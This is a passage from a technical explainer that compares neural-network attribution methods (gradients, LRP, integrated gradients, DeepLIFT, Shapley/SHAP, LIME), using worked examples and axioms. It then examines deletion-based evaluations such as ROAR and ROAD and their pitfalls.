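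A common version, the ε-rule, adds a tiny number to the denominator to keep the division stable. It takes one backward pass. In the example, the denominator is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and the relevance is 2, so $x_1$ gets 2, $x_2$ gets 1 and the bias gets −1. The three shares add up to the output of 2, but the two inputs' shares add up to 3. Koenen and Wright describe the bias as absorbing relevance, which does not happen in DeepLIFT.

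### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients moves from the reference to the input in a straight line and averages the slopes along the way:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the line passes through the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, where the sum inside the ReLU is $3\alpha - 1$. The slopes are 0 for the first third of the line and 1 for the rest, so they average 2/3. Multiplying this average by the input differences gives (4/3, 2/3), which sums to 2.

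Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually brought the result within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. If the scores do not add up to the output difference, users can use more points.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores as integrated gradients here. The sum inside the ReLU rises by 3, from −1 to 2, while the output rises by 2, so the multiplier is 2/3 and the scores are (4/3, 2/3). The methods agree because integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight line, and the average slope of a one-input function is its total rise divided by the change in its input, which is the Rescale multiplier. They therefore agree on any network with just one layer of such functions between weighted sums, but can differ when nonlinear layers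 are stacked.

### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

The game-theory rule from the earlier sections, which averages each feature's effect over all orders of switching the features on, is called the Shapley value. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, then

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

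The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. In the example, switching on $x_1$ first adds 1 and switching it on second adds 2, for an average of 3/2. Switching on $x_2$ adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for an average of 1/2. The scores (3/2, 1/2) add up to 2.

The Shapley value uses only the function's outputs at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), while integrated gradients uses only the slopes on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). A change to the function at (2, 0) would therefore alter the Shapley values without affecting integrated gradients.

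Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the network's output for all $2^n$ subsets of features, so in practice people estimate them from a sample. Sundararajan and colleagues note that even one order of the features would take 10,000 runs of the network for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels. Many of the mixtures of input and reference would also be unlike anything in the network's training data.

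Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to model predictions. They prove that, for a fixed definition of $v$, only Shapley values have three properties:

- the scores account for the whole prediction;
- absent features score zero;
- if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, its score does not fall.

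The theorem does not determine what $v$ should be. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average prediction given the known values of the features in $S$, but their estimators often fill in the missing features independently of the known ones. The two approaches can give different scores when features are correlated. Suppose two features are always equal and the model uses only the first. Filling in values independently gives the second feature a score of zero. The conditional average gives it half the credit, because knowing the second feature reveals the first. Only the score of zero matches the model ground truth, but computing it requires running the model on inputs where the two features differ, which never occur in the data. Sarpong and Commey cite researchers on both sides of this choice.

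LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) switches features on and off at random and records the model's predictions. It then fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to versions close to the original input, and uses the coefficients as scores. In the two-feature example, suppose the intact input has a weight of 1, each version with one feature missing has 1/2, and the reference has 1/4. A plain weighted fit then gives (5/3, 2/3), which adds up to 7/3. Lundberg and Lee show that a particular set of weights makes the fit return Shapley values instead. Their method, Kernel SHAP, gives infinite weight to the intact input and the reference, which forces the fit to match the model's predictions for both exactly.

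| Method | Scores at (2, 1) | Sum | Main cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 backward pass | How fast does the output change if this feature changes slightly? |
| Gradient times input | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 backward pass | What would the feature add if the present slope held from zero? |
| Occlusion | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 forward pass per feature | How far does the output fall if only this feature returns to its reference? |
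| LRP, ε-rule | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 backward pass | What share of the output's value goes to this feature, if biases also take a share? |
| Integrated gradients | (4/3, 2/3) | 2 | 20 to 300 backward passes | What does the feature add as all features move together from the reference? |
| DeepLIFT | (4/3, 2/3) | 2 | 1 backward pass | What share of each neuron's change goes to this feature? |
| Shapley value | (3/2, 1/2) | 2 | Up to $2^n$ forward passes | What does the feature add on average, over all orders of switching features on? |

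The gradient's scores also add up to 2, but only by chance. At (3, 1) they would still be (1, 1), although the output would be 3.

### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues put several of these methods into one formula. Each multiplies the input, or its difference from the reference, by a modified gradient. Backpropagation runs as usual, except that each nonlinear function $f(z)$ uses a different quantity in place of its slope:

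- gradient times input uses the actual slope, $f'(z)$;
- LRP with the ε-rule uses the ratio $f(z)/z$;
- DeepLIFT with Rescale uses $\big(f(z) - f(z^0)\big)/(z - z^0)$, where $z^0$ is the value on the reference.

In the example, where $z = 2$ and $z^0 = -1$, these are 1, 1 and 2/3. For a ReLU, the ratio $f(z)/z$ always equals the slope, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. LRP with the ε-rule is therefore the same as gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs. LRP with this rule also matches DeepLIFT with an all-zeros reference if the network has no biases and every nonlinear function maps zero to zero, because every neuron's reference activation is then zero.

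In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients also gives the same scores as those three methods, because scaling the input up from zero never switches a unit on or off and the slopes stay the same along the line. In the running example, the four methods' scores differ only because of the bias of −1. Shapley values can still differ without biases. For $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ at (3, 1), the four methods give (3, −1) and the Shapley value gives (2.5, −0.5).

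There is no general proof that DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients in deeper networks, but Ancona and colleagues found the two very highly correlated on several image classifiers. The agreement broke down in a recurrent network for film reviews, because its gates multiply activations. For example, $\max(0, x_1 - 1) \cdot \max(0, x_2)$ equals 2 at (3, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), their version of DeepLIFT uses ordinary gradients for the product and gives each input 2, a total of 4. Integrated gradients gives (4/3, 2/3). The product rule from the 2016 DeepLIFT preprint gives (1, 1), which satisfies completeness because the scores sum to the output, but still differs from integrated gradients.

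On a linear model, where the methods all agree, the scores of any subset of features add up to the effect of removing that subset. Ancona and colleagues prove that no scores can do this for every subset on a nonlinear model. In the ReLU example, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 2, removing $x_2$ lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2. Scores that match the single removals would be 2 and 1, which add up to 3 instead of 2. This matters for deletion tests, since scores that are right for single removals may be wrong for joint ones.

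### DeepSHAP

Lundberg and Lee first connected DeepLIFT to Shapley values in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), which describes DeepLIFT's scores as Shapley values for a linearised version of the network. DeepSHAP builds on this connection by computing Shapley values for small components of the network, turning them into multipliers and combining the multipliers using DeepLIFT's chain rule.

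Rescale only approximates the Shapley value because it treats a weighted sum and the ReLU after it as separate steps, as Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) explain in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*. It gives the ReLU's single input the correct credit, then divides that credit in proportion to the terms of the sum. The Shapley value treats both steps as one function. This is why DeepSHAP gives (4/3, 2/3) in the example instead of (3/2, 1/2), although Sarpong and Commey describe it as exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single reference. RevealCancel generally comes closer because it computes exact Shapley values for the positive and negative groups. In a small experiment by Chen and colleagues, with a ReLU of four inputs and 100 random points, a modified RevealCancel rule came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did, and slightly closer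 than the original RevealCancel.

Chen and colleagues also corrected how DeepSHAP used its references. The 2017 version compared each input with the average of the data. They prove that Shapley values require computing scores against each reference separately and then averaging the scores. The two procedures can give different results. Suppose the references for the running example are (0, 0) and (4, 2). Their average is (2, 1), the same as the input, so the old procedure gives both features zero. Against the separate references, DeepLIFT's scores are (4/3, 2/3) and (−2, −1), which average to (−1/3, −1/6).

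*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen et al., 2021) found that an all-black reference gave low scores to dark regions of CIFAR-10 photographs, and that using 1,000 randomly chosen references removed this bias. The paper also notes that the choice of references "changes the scientific question". In one example, a network predicted a high risk of death for a 67-year-old man. His age and sex explained most of the high prediction when he was compared with the general population, but little of it when he was compared with other men over 60.

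The approximation tends to get worse as credit passes through more nonlinear layers, according to Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*. They avoid most of this by stopping DeepLIFT at the last convolutional layer. Their method is a variant of Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image instead of single pixels. An image network's last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse maps $A^k$, each showing where some pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average slope of the class score with respect to it, adds the maps together and keeps the positive part:

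$$L = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in a map. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. Jung and Oh replace the average slope with the map's total DeepLIFT score. In networks such as ResNet, everything after that layer is linear, so these scores are the exact Shapley values of the maps.

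### Two networks that compute the same function

The main theoretical objection to DeepLIFT came from Sundararajan and colleagues in 2017. They argue that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Their reason is that attribution means dividing credit for the output among the inputs, and this definition does not depend on how the network computes the output.

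A slightly simplified version of their counterexample uses the functions

$$f = \max(0,\; x_1 - 1 - x_2), \qquad g = \max\big(0,\; \max(0,\, x_1 - 1) - x_2\big).$$

The two networks give the same output whenever neither input is negative. (The original networks also pass each input through a ReLU, which makes their outputs equal everywhere and does not affect the scores here.) At (3, 1) both output 1, and at the reference (0, 0) both output 0.

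For $f$, the sum inside the ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by 1, so DeepLIFT's multiplier is 0.5 and the scores are (1.5, −0.5). For $g$, the inner ReLU's output rises from 0 to 2 as $x_1$ rises from 0 to 3. The outer ReLU's input is 0 at the reference, so its output rises by as much as its input. Its multiplier is therefore 1, and the scores are (2, −1). Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both functions because, along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), both are flat for the first half and have slopes of 1 in $x_1$ and −1 in $x_2$ for the second.

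This happens because DeepLIFT divides credit wherever several inputs are combined, using only the total changes at that point, and one of $f$ and $g$ applies the threshold before $x_1$ and $x_2$ are combined while the other applies it after. Sundararajan and colleagues say the cause is that the chain rule fails for finite steps, but in a chain of one-input functions the finite ratios multiply correctly because the intermediate differences cancel.

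RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, because each of its groups contains just one input and the rule therefore returns Shapley values. It doesn't solve the problem in general. For inputs that are not negative, the running example $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ can also be written as

$$\max(0,\, x_1 - 1) + \max\big(0,\; x_2 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1)\big).$$

At (2, 1), both Rescale and RevealCancel give (1.5, 0.5) for this version, compared with (4/3, 2/3) for the original.

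The objection also applies to some versions of LRP. A version that shares all the relevance among the inputs gives (1.5, −0.5) for $f$ and (2, −1) for $g$. But if biases receive their share of relevance, the ε-rule equals gradient times input, so it gives (3, −1) for both. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, has a different fault. It discards negative signals at each ReLU, so in the original form of $g$ it always gives $x_2$ a score of zero, even where raising $x_2$ lowers the output.

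The table compares the methods on completeness, implementation invariance and linearity. Linearity means that if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of their attributions.

| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient times input | Only in special cases, such as ReLU networks without biases | Yes | Yes |
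| Occlusion | Only in special cases, such as features that do not interact | Yes | Yes |
| LRP, ε-rule | Only if the biases' shares count | Yes | In ReLU networks |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT with Rescale as implementation invariant, but $f$ and $g$ are a counterexample. The table also shows that these three properties don't distinguish integrated gradients from the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues used further axioms to argue that integrated gradients is the natural choice. Other researchers found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives four new sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a stated class of methods.

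### Should an explanation depend on the mechanism?

A defender of DeepLIFT can reply that an explanation of how a network computes its output should change when the computation changes. In $g$, a hidden neuron computes how far $x_1$ exceeds 1, and a second neuron subtracts $x_2$ from the result. The scores (2, −1) match those two steps exactly.

Networks with identical outputs can differ in ways that matter. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two systems that answer every question in modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) with the same confidence. One stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers, and the other applies one shared rule. Changing a stored answer need not affect any other answer, but changing the rule affects many at once. An account of the mechanism that treated the two systems alike would therefore be wrong.

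This reply is stronger for scores on hidden neurons than for scores on inputs. Someone who sees only (2, −1) cannot tell which mechanism produced it. Some differences in the code also don't matter to the user, such as the two ways of writing a minimum that receive different scores in Captum. Sundararajan and colleagues add that training may reach either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, depending on the initial weights. Someone comparing DeepLIFT scores from two such networks could wrongly conclude that they respond to different features.

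However, implementation invariance is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because it covers only networks that agree on every possible input. In the DNA example from the previous section, shifting a neuron's weights and bias left its activation unchanged for every real sequence but changed it for an all-zeros input. Integrated gradients with an all-zeros reference would also give different scores before and after that shift, because its path includes inputs that are not real sequences.

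### Extending the rules to transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which contain operations that DeepLIFT's original rules do not cover. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, or vector, and updates these vectors layer by layer. An attention layer compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of other tokens. A softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors. This multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. Normalisation layers divide each vector by a measure of its size, so each number in the result depends on every number in the original vector.

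The attention weights themselves are a tempting substitute for an attribution, but Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that very different weights can lead to nearly the same prediction. Researchers have instead extended LRP and related methods to the whole network. A recent example is Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, whose method scores every token with one forward and one backward pass. DePass, a 2025 method by Hong and colleagues, sends each component's contribution forward through a partly frozen network, and Jantsch and colleagues say this takes a separate pass per component. They work backwards from the output instead:

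1. Run the model once and store its activations.
2. Take the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of the token under study.
3. Pass this vector back through each layer, using a linear approximation of the layer, and add the result to the vector itself, because each layer also adds its output to its input.
4. Score each input token by multiplying its starting vector, number by number, with the vector that arrives at its position, and adding up the products.

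For normalisation, Jantsch and colleagues hold the divisor at its value from the forward pass, so the layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers. With ordinary gradients, gradient times input would give scores that sum to zero across the vector, because doubling every number in the vector also doubles the divisor and leaves the result unchanged. Holding the divisor constant avoids this cancellation but ignores each number's effect on the divisor.

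If the attention weights are held fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the value vectors, which the Linear rule could handle. But a token can also matter because it directs attention towards another token, and a method that holds the weights fixed would give it no credit for this effect. Jantsch and colleagues therefore pass credit back along separate paths for the values, queries and keys, with shares that add up to 1.

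The query and key paths pass through the softmax, where LRP's ratio of output to input is unstable. If three tokens all have a comparison score near zero, each gets a weight of about 1/3, and dividing 1/3 by a number near zero gives an enormous ratio. The method instead uses the softmax's local slopes, following a 2024 extension of LRP by Achtibat and colleagues. This is stable but violates completeness, so users can no longer check a calculation by adding up the scores.

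The feed-forward layers in these models multiply a signal by a gate, as recurrent networks do. Crediting each factor with the whole product would count it twice, so Jantsch and colleagues again assign shares that add up to 1, which the user has to choose. Equal shares match the 2016 DeepLIFT product rule when both reference values are zero. Giving the signal the whole share matches Poerner and colleagues' treatment of gates as fixed weights.

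Jantsch and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by replacing tokens' starting vectors with zeros. They measured the probability of the correct next token when only the top-ranked tokens remained, and subtracted the probability when only those tokens were missing. On a set of factual sentences, the averaged difference was 28.1 points for their method, 19.6 for the last layer's attention weights, 14.6 for integrated gradients, 8.7 for gradient times input and 8.6 for a random ranking. On a reading-comprehension dataset, their method led by much less, with 74.8 points against 72.4 for attention weights averaged across the model. The comparison did not include any version of LRP or DeepLIFT, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new treatment of attention and gates.

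## Scoring an attribution by deleting the features it ranks highest

The deletion test removes the features an attribution ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. If the attribution correctly identifies what the prediction depends on, removing these features should change the prediction more than removing others. The test needs only a model, an input and an attribution, so a computer can run it on any network, whether the features are pixels, words or DNA letters. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, credit it to a 2015 paper by Samek and colleagues and call it the most widely known test of its kind.

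### Deletion and insertion curves

The procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature, or a small batch of them, with a fill-in value such as zero, the average colour or random noise.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record its output for the original class.
4. Continue down the ranking, then average the recorded outputs.

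If $x_k$ is the input with its $k$ highest-ranked features removed, the score after $L$ steps is

$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} F(x_k).$$

The score is roughly the area under the curve of the model's output against the number of features removed. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a lower score is better.

One common variant removes the lowest-ranked features first, so the output should stay high for as long as possible. Another common variant, insertion, starts from a blank input and adds the highest-ranked features first, so the output should rise quickly. The table shows deletion and both variants for the model $F = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$, with a fill-in value of 0 and every input equal to 1, which gives an output of 10.

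| Ranking | Highest first (low is good) | Lowest first (high is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6, 3, 1, 0: average 2.5 | 9, 7, 4, 0: average 5 | 4, 7, 9, 10: average 7.5 |
| Top two swapped | 7, 3, 1, 0: average 2.75 | 9, 7, 3, 0: average 4.75 | 3, 7, 9, 10: average 7.25 |
| Reversed | 9, 7, 4, 0: average 5 | 6, 3, 1, 0: average 2.5 | 1, 3, 6, 10: average 5 |

Insertion and lowest-first removal produce the same altered inputs in opposite order, so they give the same information if both run to the end. Many tests stop early. Gevaert and colleagues, for example, remove at most 15% of the pixels, because removing more makes the image less like a real photograph. With that limit, highest-first removal checks only the top of the ranking, and lowest-first removal checks only the bottom.

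All three scores depend on the order of the features, not the size of the attributions. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two attributions for three features, (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100). Both produce the same curve, although the second gives the last feature nearly all the credit. A deletion test therefore can't check completeness or show whether the top-ranked feature matters slightly more than the next one or a hundred times more.

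### Turning one digit into another

Shrikumar and colleagues used a version of this test to compare DeepLIFT with other methods. They trained a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to change an image of one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels.

For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of them, or 20% of the image. To turn an 8 into a 3, a good method should select the strokes on the left that close the loops. They scored each method by the change in the log-odds of the target digit against the original. For a softmax output, these log-odds are the target's logit minus the original's. If the logits for 8 and 3 started at 12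 and 4 and ended at 6 and 7, the log-odds of a 3 would rise from −8 to 1, an increase of 9.

Over 1,000 test images, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel produced larger increases than the other backpropagation methods and versions of DeepLIFT that used Rescale in some layers. Integrated gradients did about as well with 5 steps as with 10. It also did about as well as gradient times input, so Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation and thresholds, two of the problems DeepLIFT was designed to solve, are uncommon on these images. DeepLIFT's lead therefore probably came from how RevealCancel handles inputs that work against each other. Guided backpropagation did poorly at telling the digits apart, perhaps because it discards negative signals.

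Digits suit this test unusually well because they have two advantages that photographs lack. Erasing part of an 8 to the black background can leave a believable 3. The reference was also black, so the test compared the original pixels with the same values that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients used.

### When the damage causes the fall

A photograph with a tenth of its pixels painted grey is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the network's training data. The network's output may therefore fall because the picture is damaged, even if the removed pixels contained little of the evidence for its prediction.

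Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, which was 76.68% accurate on clean images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%, close to guessing. But a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged images still contained most of the information needed to name the object, and the original network couldn't use it.

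The attribution methods rank different pixels highest, so deleting those pixels damages the picture differently for each method. Some deletions are scattered over the whole picture and others remove a solid region, and a network may react differently to the two. Even a comparison between methods may therefore be unreliable.

### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which retrains the network after each removal. They computed attributions for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the result. If an attribution is good, removing these pixels should remove so much information that even the new network does badly. They repeated this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, on three datasets and for 18 methods. They also ran the opposite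 test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest. Training five networks on each of the 540 altered datasets took about 2,700 runs.

The table gives some of the ImageNet results. The Sobel filter marks edges and, like the random ranking, uses nothing from the network. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image.

| Ranking | Accuracy with the top 90% removed (low is good) | Accuracy with only the top 10% kept (high is good) |
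|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |

When the top pixels were removed, the three standard methods did worse than random selection and VarGrad did far better. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the standard methods were no better than guessing. But when the top pixels were kept, the standard methods did better than random selection and VarGrad did 10 points worse. Hooker and colleagues gave this second test less weight because most methods scored within a narrow range. Still, it is hard to explain how a useless ranking could select a tenth of the pixels that works better than a random tenth.

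*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) offered an explanation based on the signs of the scores. ROAR removes the features with the most positive scores first, so those with large negative scores are removed last. Part of the object itself can have a negative score. Suppose a patch of a kite adds 1 to the logit for "kite" and 2 to the logit of every other class. The patch lowers the probability of "kite", so it gets a negative score for that probability, but it may still help a new network recognise kites. Cai and colleagues found that ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores brought the retrained accuracy for integrated gradients 6% below that for random removal. This fits an earlier result from Hooker and colleagues, in which squaring the scores before ranking moved the standard methods from slightly worse than random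 to slightly better.

### The retrained network is a different network

A more basic objection is that ROAR never tests the network that the attribution explains. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for this reason. They argue that it measures which features are informative in the data, while attribution methods are meant to show which features a particular model uses.

ROAR can give a bad score to a correct attribution. For the horse classifier that relied on a watermark, a correct attribution highlights the watermark. If experimenters remove the watermark from every picture and retrain, the new classifier can learn to recognise the horse instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, and ROAR scores the attribution badly.

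An experiment that Hooker and colleagues designed to support retraining has the same difficulty. They generated examples with 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is nonzero for just four features, so only those four contain any trace of $z$. All 16 contain the much stronger noise $\eta$. Hooker and colleagues then removed the 12 uninformative features first, the worst possible order. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, so a terrible ranking looked good. With retraining, it didn't fall until the informative features started to go.

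They treat the early fall in accuracy as an error in the test, which is correct only if the standard is the data ground truth. A linear model trained on all 16 features benefits from giving weight to the 12 uninformative ones, because they contain the same noise as the other four and subtracting it uncovers the signal. Removing them therefore takes away information the model uses. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone, so its accuracy holds up.

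Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model as well. This argument is reasonable for large drops but much weaker when accuracy stays high, since the new model may have switched to evidence that the original did not use. Sarpong and Commey still consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, because it controls for the off-distribution problem.

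As a compromise, Cai and colleagues keep the highest-ranked pixels, freeze the network's hidden layers and retrain only its last layer, on a tenth of the training data. The network still detects the same features, and retraining can change only how it combines them. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They also run the test with the highest-ranked pixels removed, and score each method by the area between the two accuracy curves.

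On ImageNet with ResNet-50, integrated gradients scored 21.50, SmoothGrad 9.58 and the plain gradient 2.84. On Swin-T, an image transformer, integrated gradients scored only 3.31 and SmoothGrad 14.43. Integrated gradients had led in smaller experiments by Cai and colleagues, who took this as a sign that the test worked because integrated gradients has the strongest theory. Since they used its lead to validate the test, the test can't be independent evidence that integrated gradients is best, and the Swin-T result shows that the expected order doesn't always appear.

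### The shape of the hole

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed region. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A perfect attribution marks the object, so the test blanks out the correct side every time. The retrained network can then reach 100% accuracy just by finding the blank area, which gives the perfect attribution the worst possible score.

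Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the pattern of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the pattern of removed pixels. The third cancels the second if nobody can infer the pattern from the altered image, but is zero if the holes are plainly visible. In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels contribute 0 bits and the visible hole contributes 1 bit, enough to determine the answer.

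Li and colleagues show how much such a cue can raise accuracy. They erased the centre of every picture in CIFAR-10, removing most of the object, and a retrained network scored below 70%. When they also erased a small area near the edge, in a place that depended on the class, a retrained network scored 88%.

Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, so that the pattern of removals is harder to see. The filled-in images are close enough to real ones that skipping the retraining made no significant difference to the results in their experiments. Skipping it saves up to 99% of the computation and addresses the objection about the retrained network, because it keeps the original network. In their tests, highest-first and lowest-first removal also agreed much better than before.

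The shape of the holes affects how much information is lost, even when the holes are hidden. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds in two ways that did not depend on any model. A retrained network was 61.95% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 5.33% accurate when they formed one random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other, so a network can make up for scattered gaps but not for a large hole. ROAR would therefore score the random rectangle far above the random pixels, though neither explains a model's predictions.

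Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several attribution methods and control rankings before running the tests. The blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. They point out that blurring cannot add information about the model, because it uses only the map. This is weaker evidence than the rectangle, since blurring could still make a map more accurate by averaging out noise if neighbouring pixels have similar importance. But even without added blur, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. VarGrad's success in the earlier table may have a similar cause, as Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects.

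### How the settings change the winner

The choice of fill-in values can reverse a comparison between two attributions, even for a linear model. Suppose $F = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ and the input is (2, 2.5), so the output is 11. Relative to a reference of (0, 0), the correct scores are 6 and 5, so $x_1$ ranks first. If the test uses fill-in values of 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 3 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 5. The correct attribution then does worse than one with the opposite order, only because the fill-in values differ from the reference.

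Cai and colleagues therefore criticise fill-in methods like ROAD's for choosing the replacement values separately from the reference that gives the scores their meaning. But if different methods use different references, any single fill-in value favours some of them. Gevaert and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues, which found that both the fill-in value and the order of removal strongly affected the scores.

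Duan, Li and colleagues ran the broadest check of these settings in 2024, using a benchmark called Meta-Rank, which they describe in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. They tested eight methods in 26 cases that combined six network designs, four datasets and both orders of removal. They compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, and called anything above 0.8 strong.

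- Between different networks on the same dataset, the correlation was strong in 2 of 18 comparisons.
- Between different datasets with the same network design, it was strong in 5 of 18.
- Between highest-first and lowest-first removal, it was never strong.
- With ROAD's fill-in, no pair among the four cases they tried had a strong correlation.

The order of the methods barely changed when Duan and colleagues tested one network after 50, 100, 150 and 200 rounds of training. The disagreement is therefore unlikely to be random noise, and a result may be reliable for the exact setting that produced it.

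Duan and colleagues combine the 26 rankings into one list, based on how often each method beats each of the others. Gradient times input came first with a score of 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. The plain gradient scored −0.05, and an older method called deconvolution came last with −3.97. Duan and colleagues hope that a wide range of cases will even out the bias from removing pixels. Averaging can even out errors that differ from case to case. But all 26 cases involve removing pixels from photographs, and any bias they share because of this would remain.

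### What the test can establish, and where it becomes circular

A deletion test without retraining measures how much the model's output changes when particular features are set to particular values, and this measurement needs no ground truth. If replacing five pixels changes the output from "ship" to "car", the output depends on at least one of them, though the model may be responding to the damage to the image rather than to the loss of what those pixels showed. Training a model to expect missing parts, as in the controlled experiments in a later section, can remove most of that doubt.

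An unchanged output is much weaker evidence. In the saturated network from the first section, the output falls only after both inputs are deleted. The deletion curve is the same whichever input is deleted first, so the test cannot distinguish an even split of the credit from a very uneven one.

The test is circular when a method computes its scores by deletion. Occlusion, for example, gives the highest score to the feature whose removal lowers the output most. If the test replaces deleted features with the same value that occlusion used, no other method can beat occlusion on the first deletion, because that step repeats occlusion's calculation.

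Other methods can do better than occlusion after the first deletion, because features interact. The function $F = 3\max(x_1, x_2) + x_3$ equals 4 when all three inputs are 1. Occlusion gives the scores (0, 0, 1), since removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone leaves the maximum unchanged. Removing $x_3$ first gives outputs of 3, 3 and 0, an average of 2. The Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5, 1), which put $x_3$ last and give outputs of 4, 1 and 0, an average of about 1.67. Occlusion therefore does better than the Shapley values if the test stops after one feature, but worse if it runs to the end.

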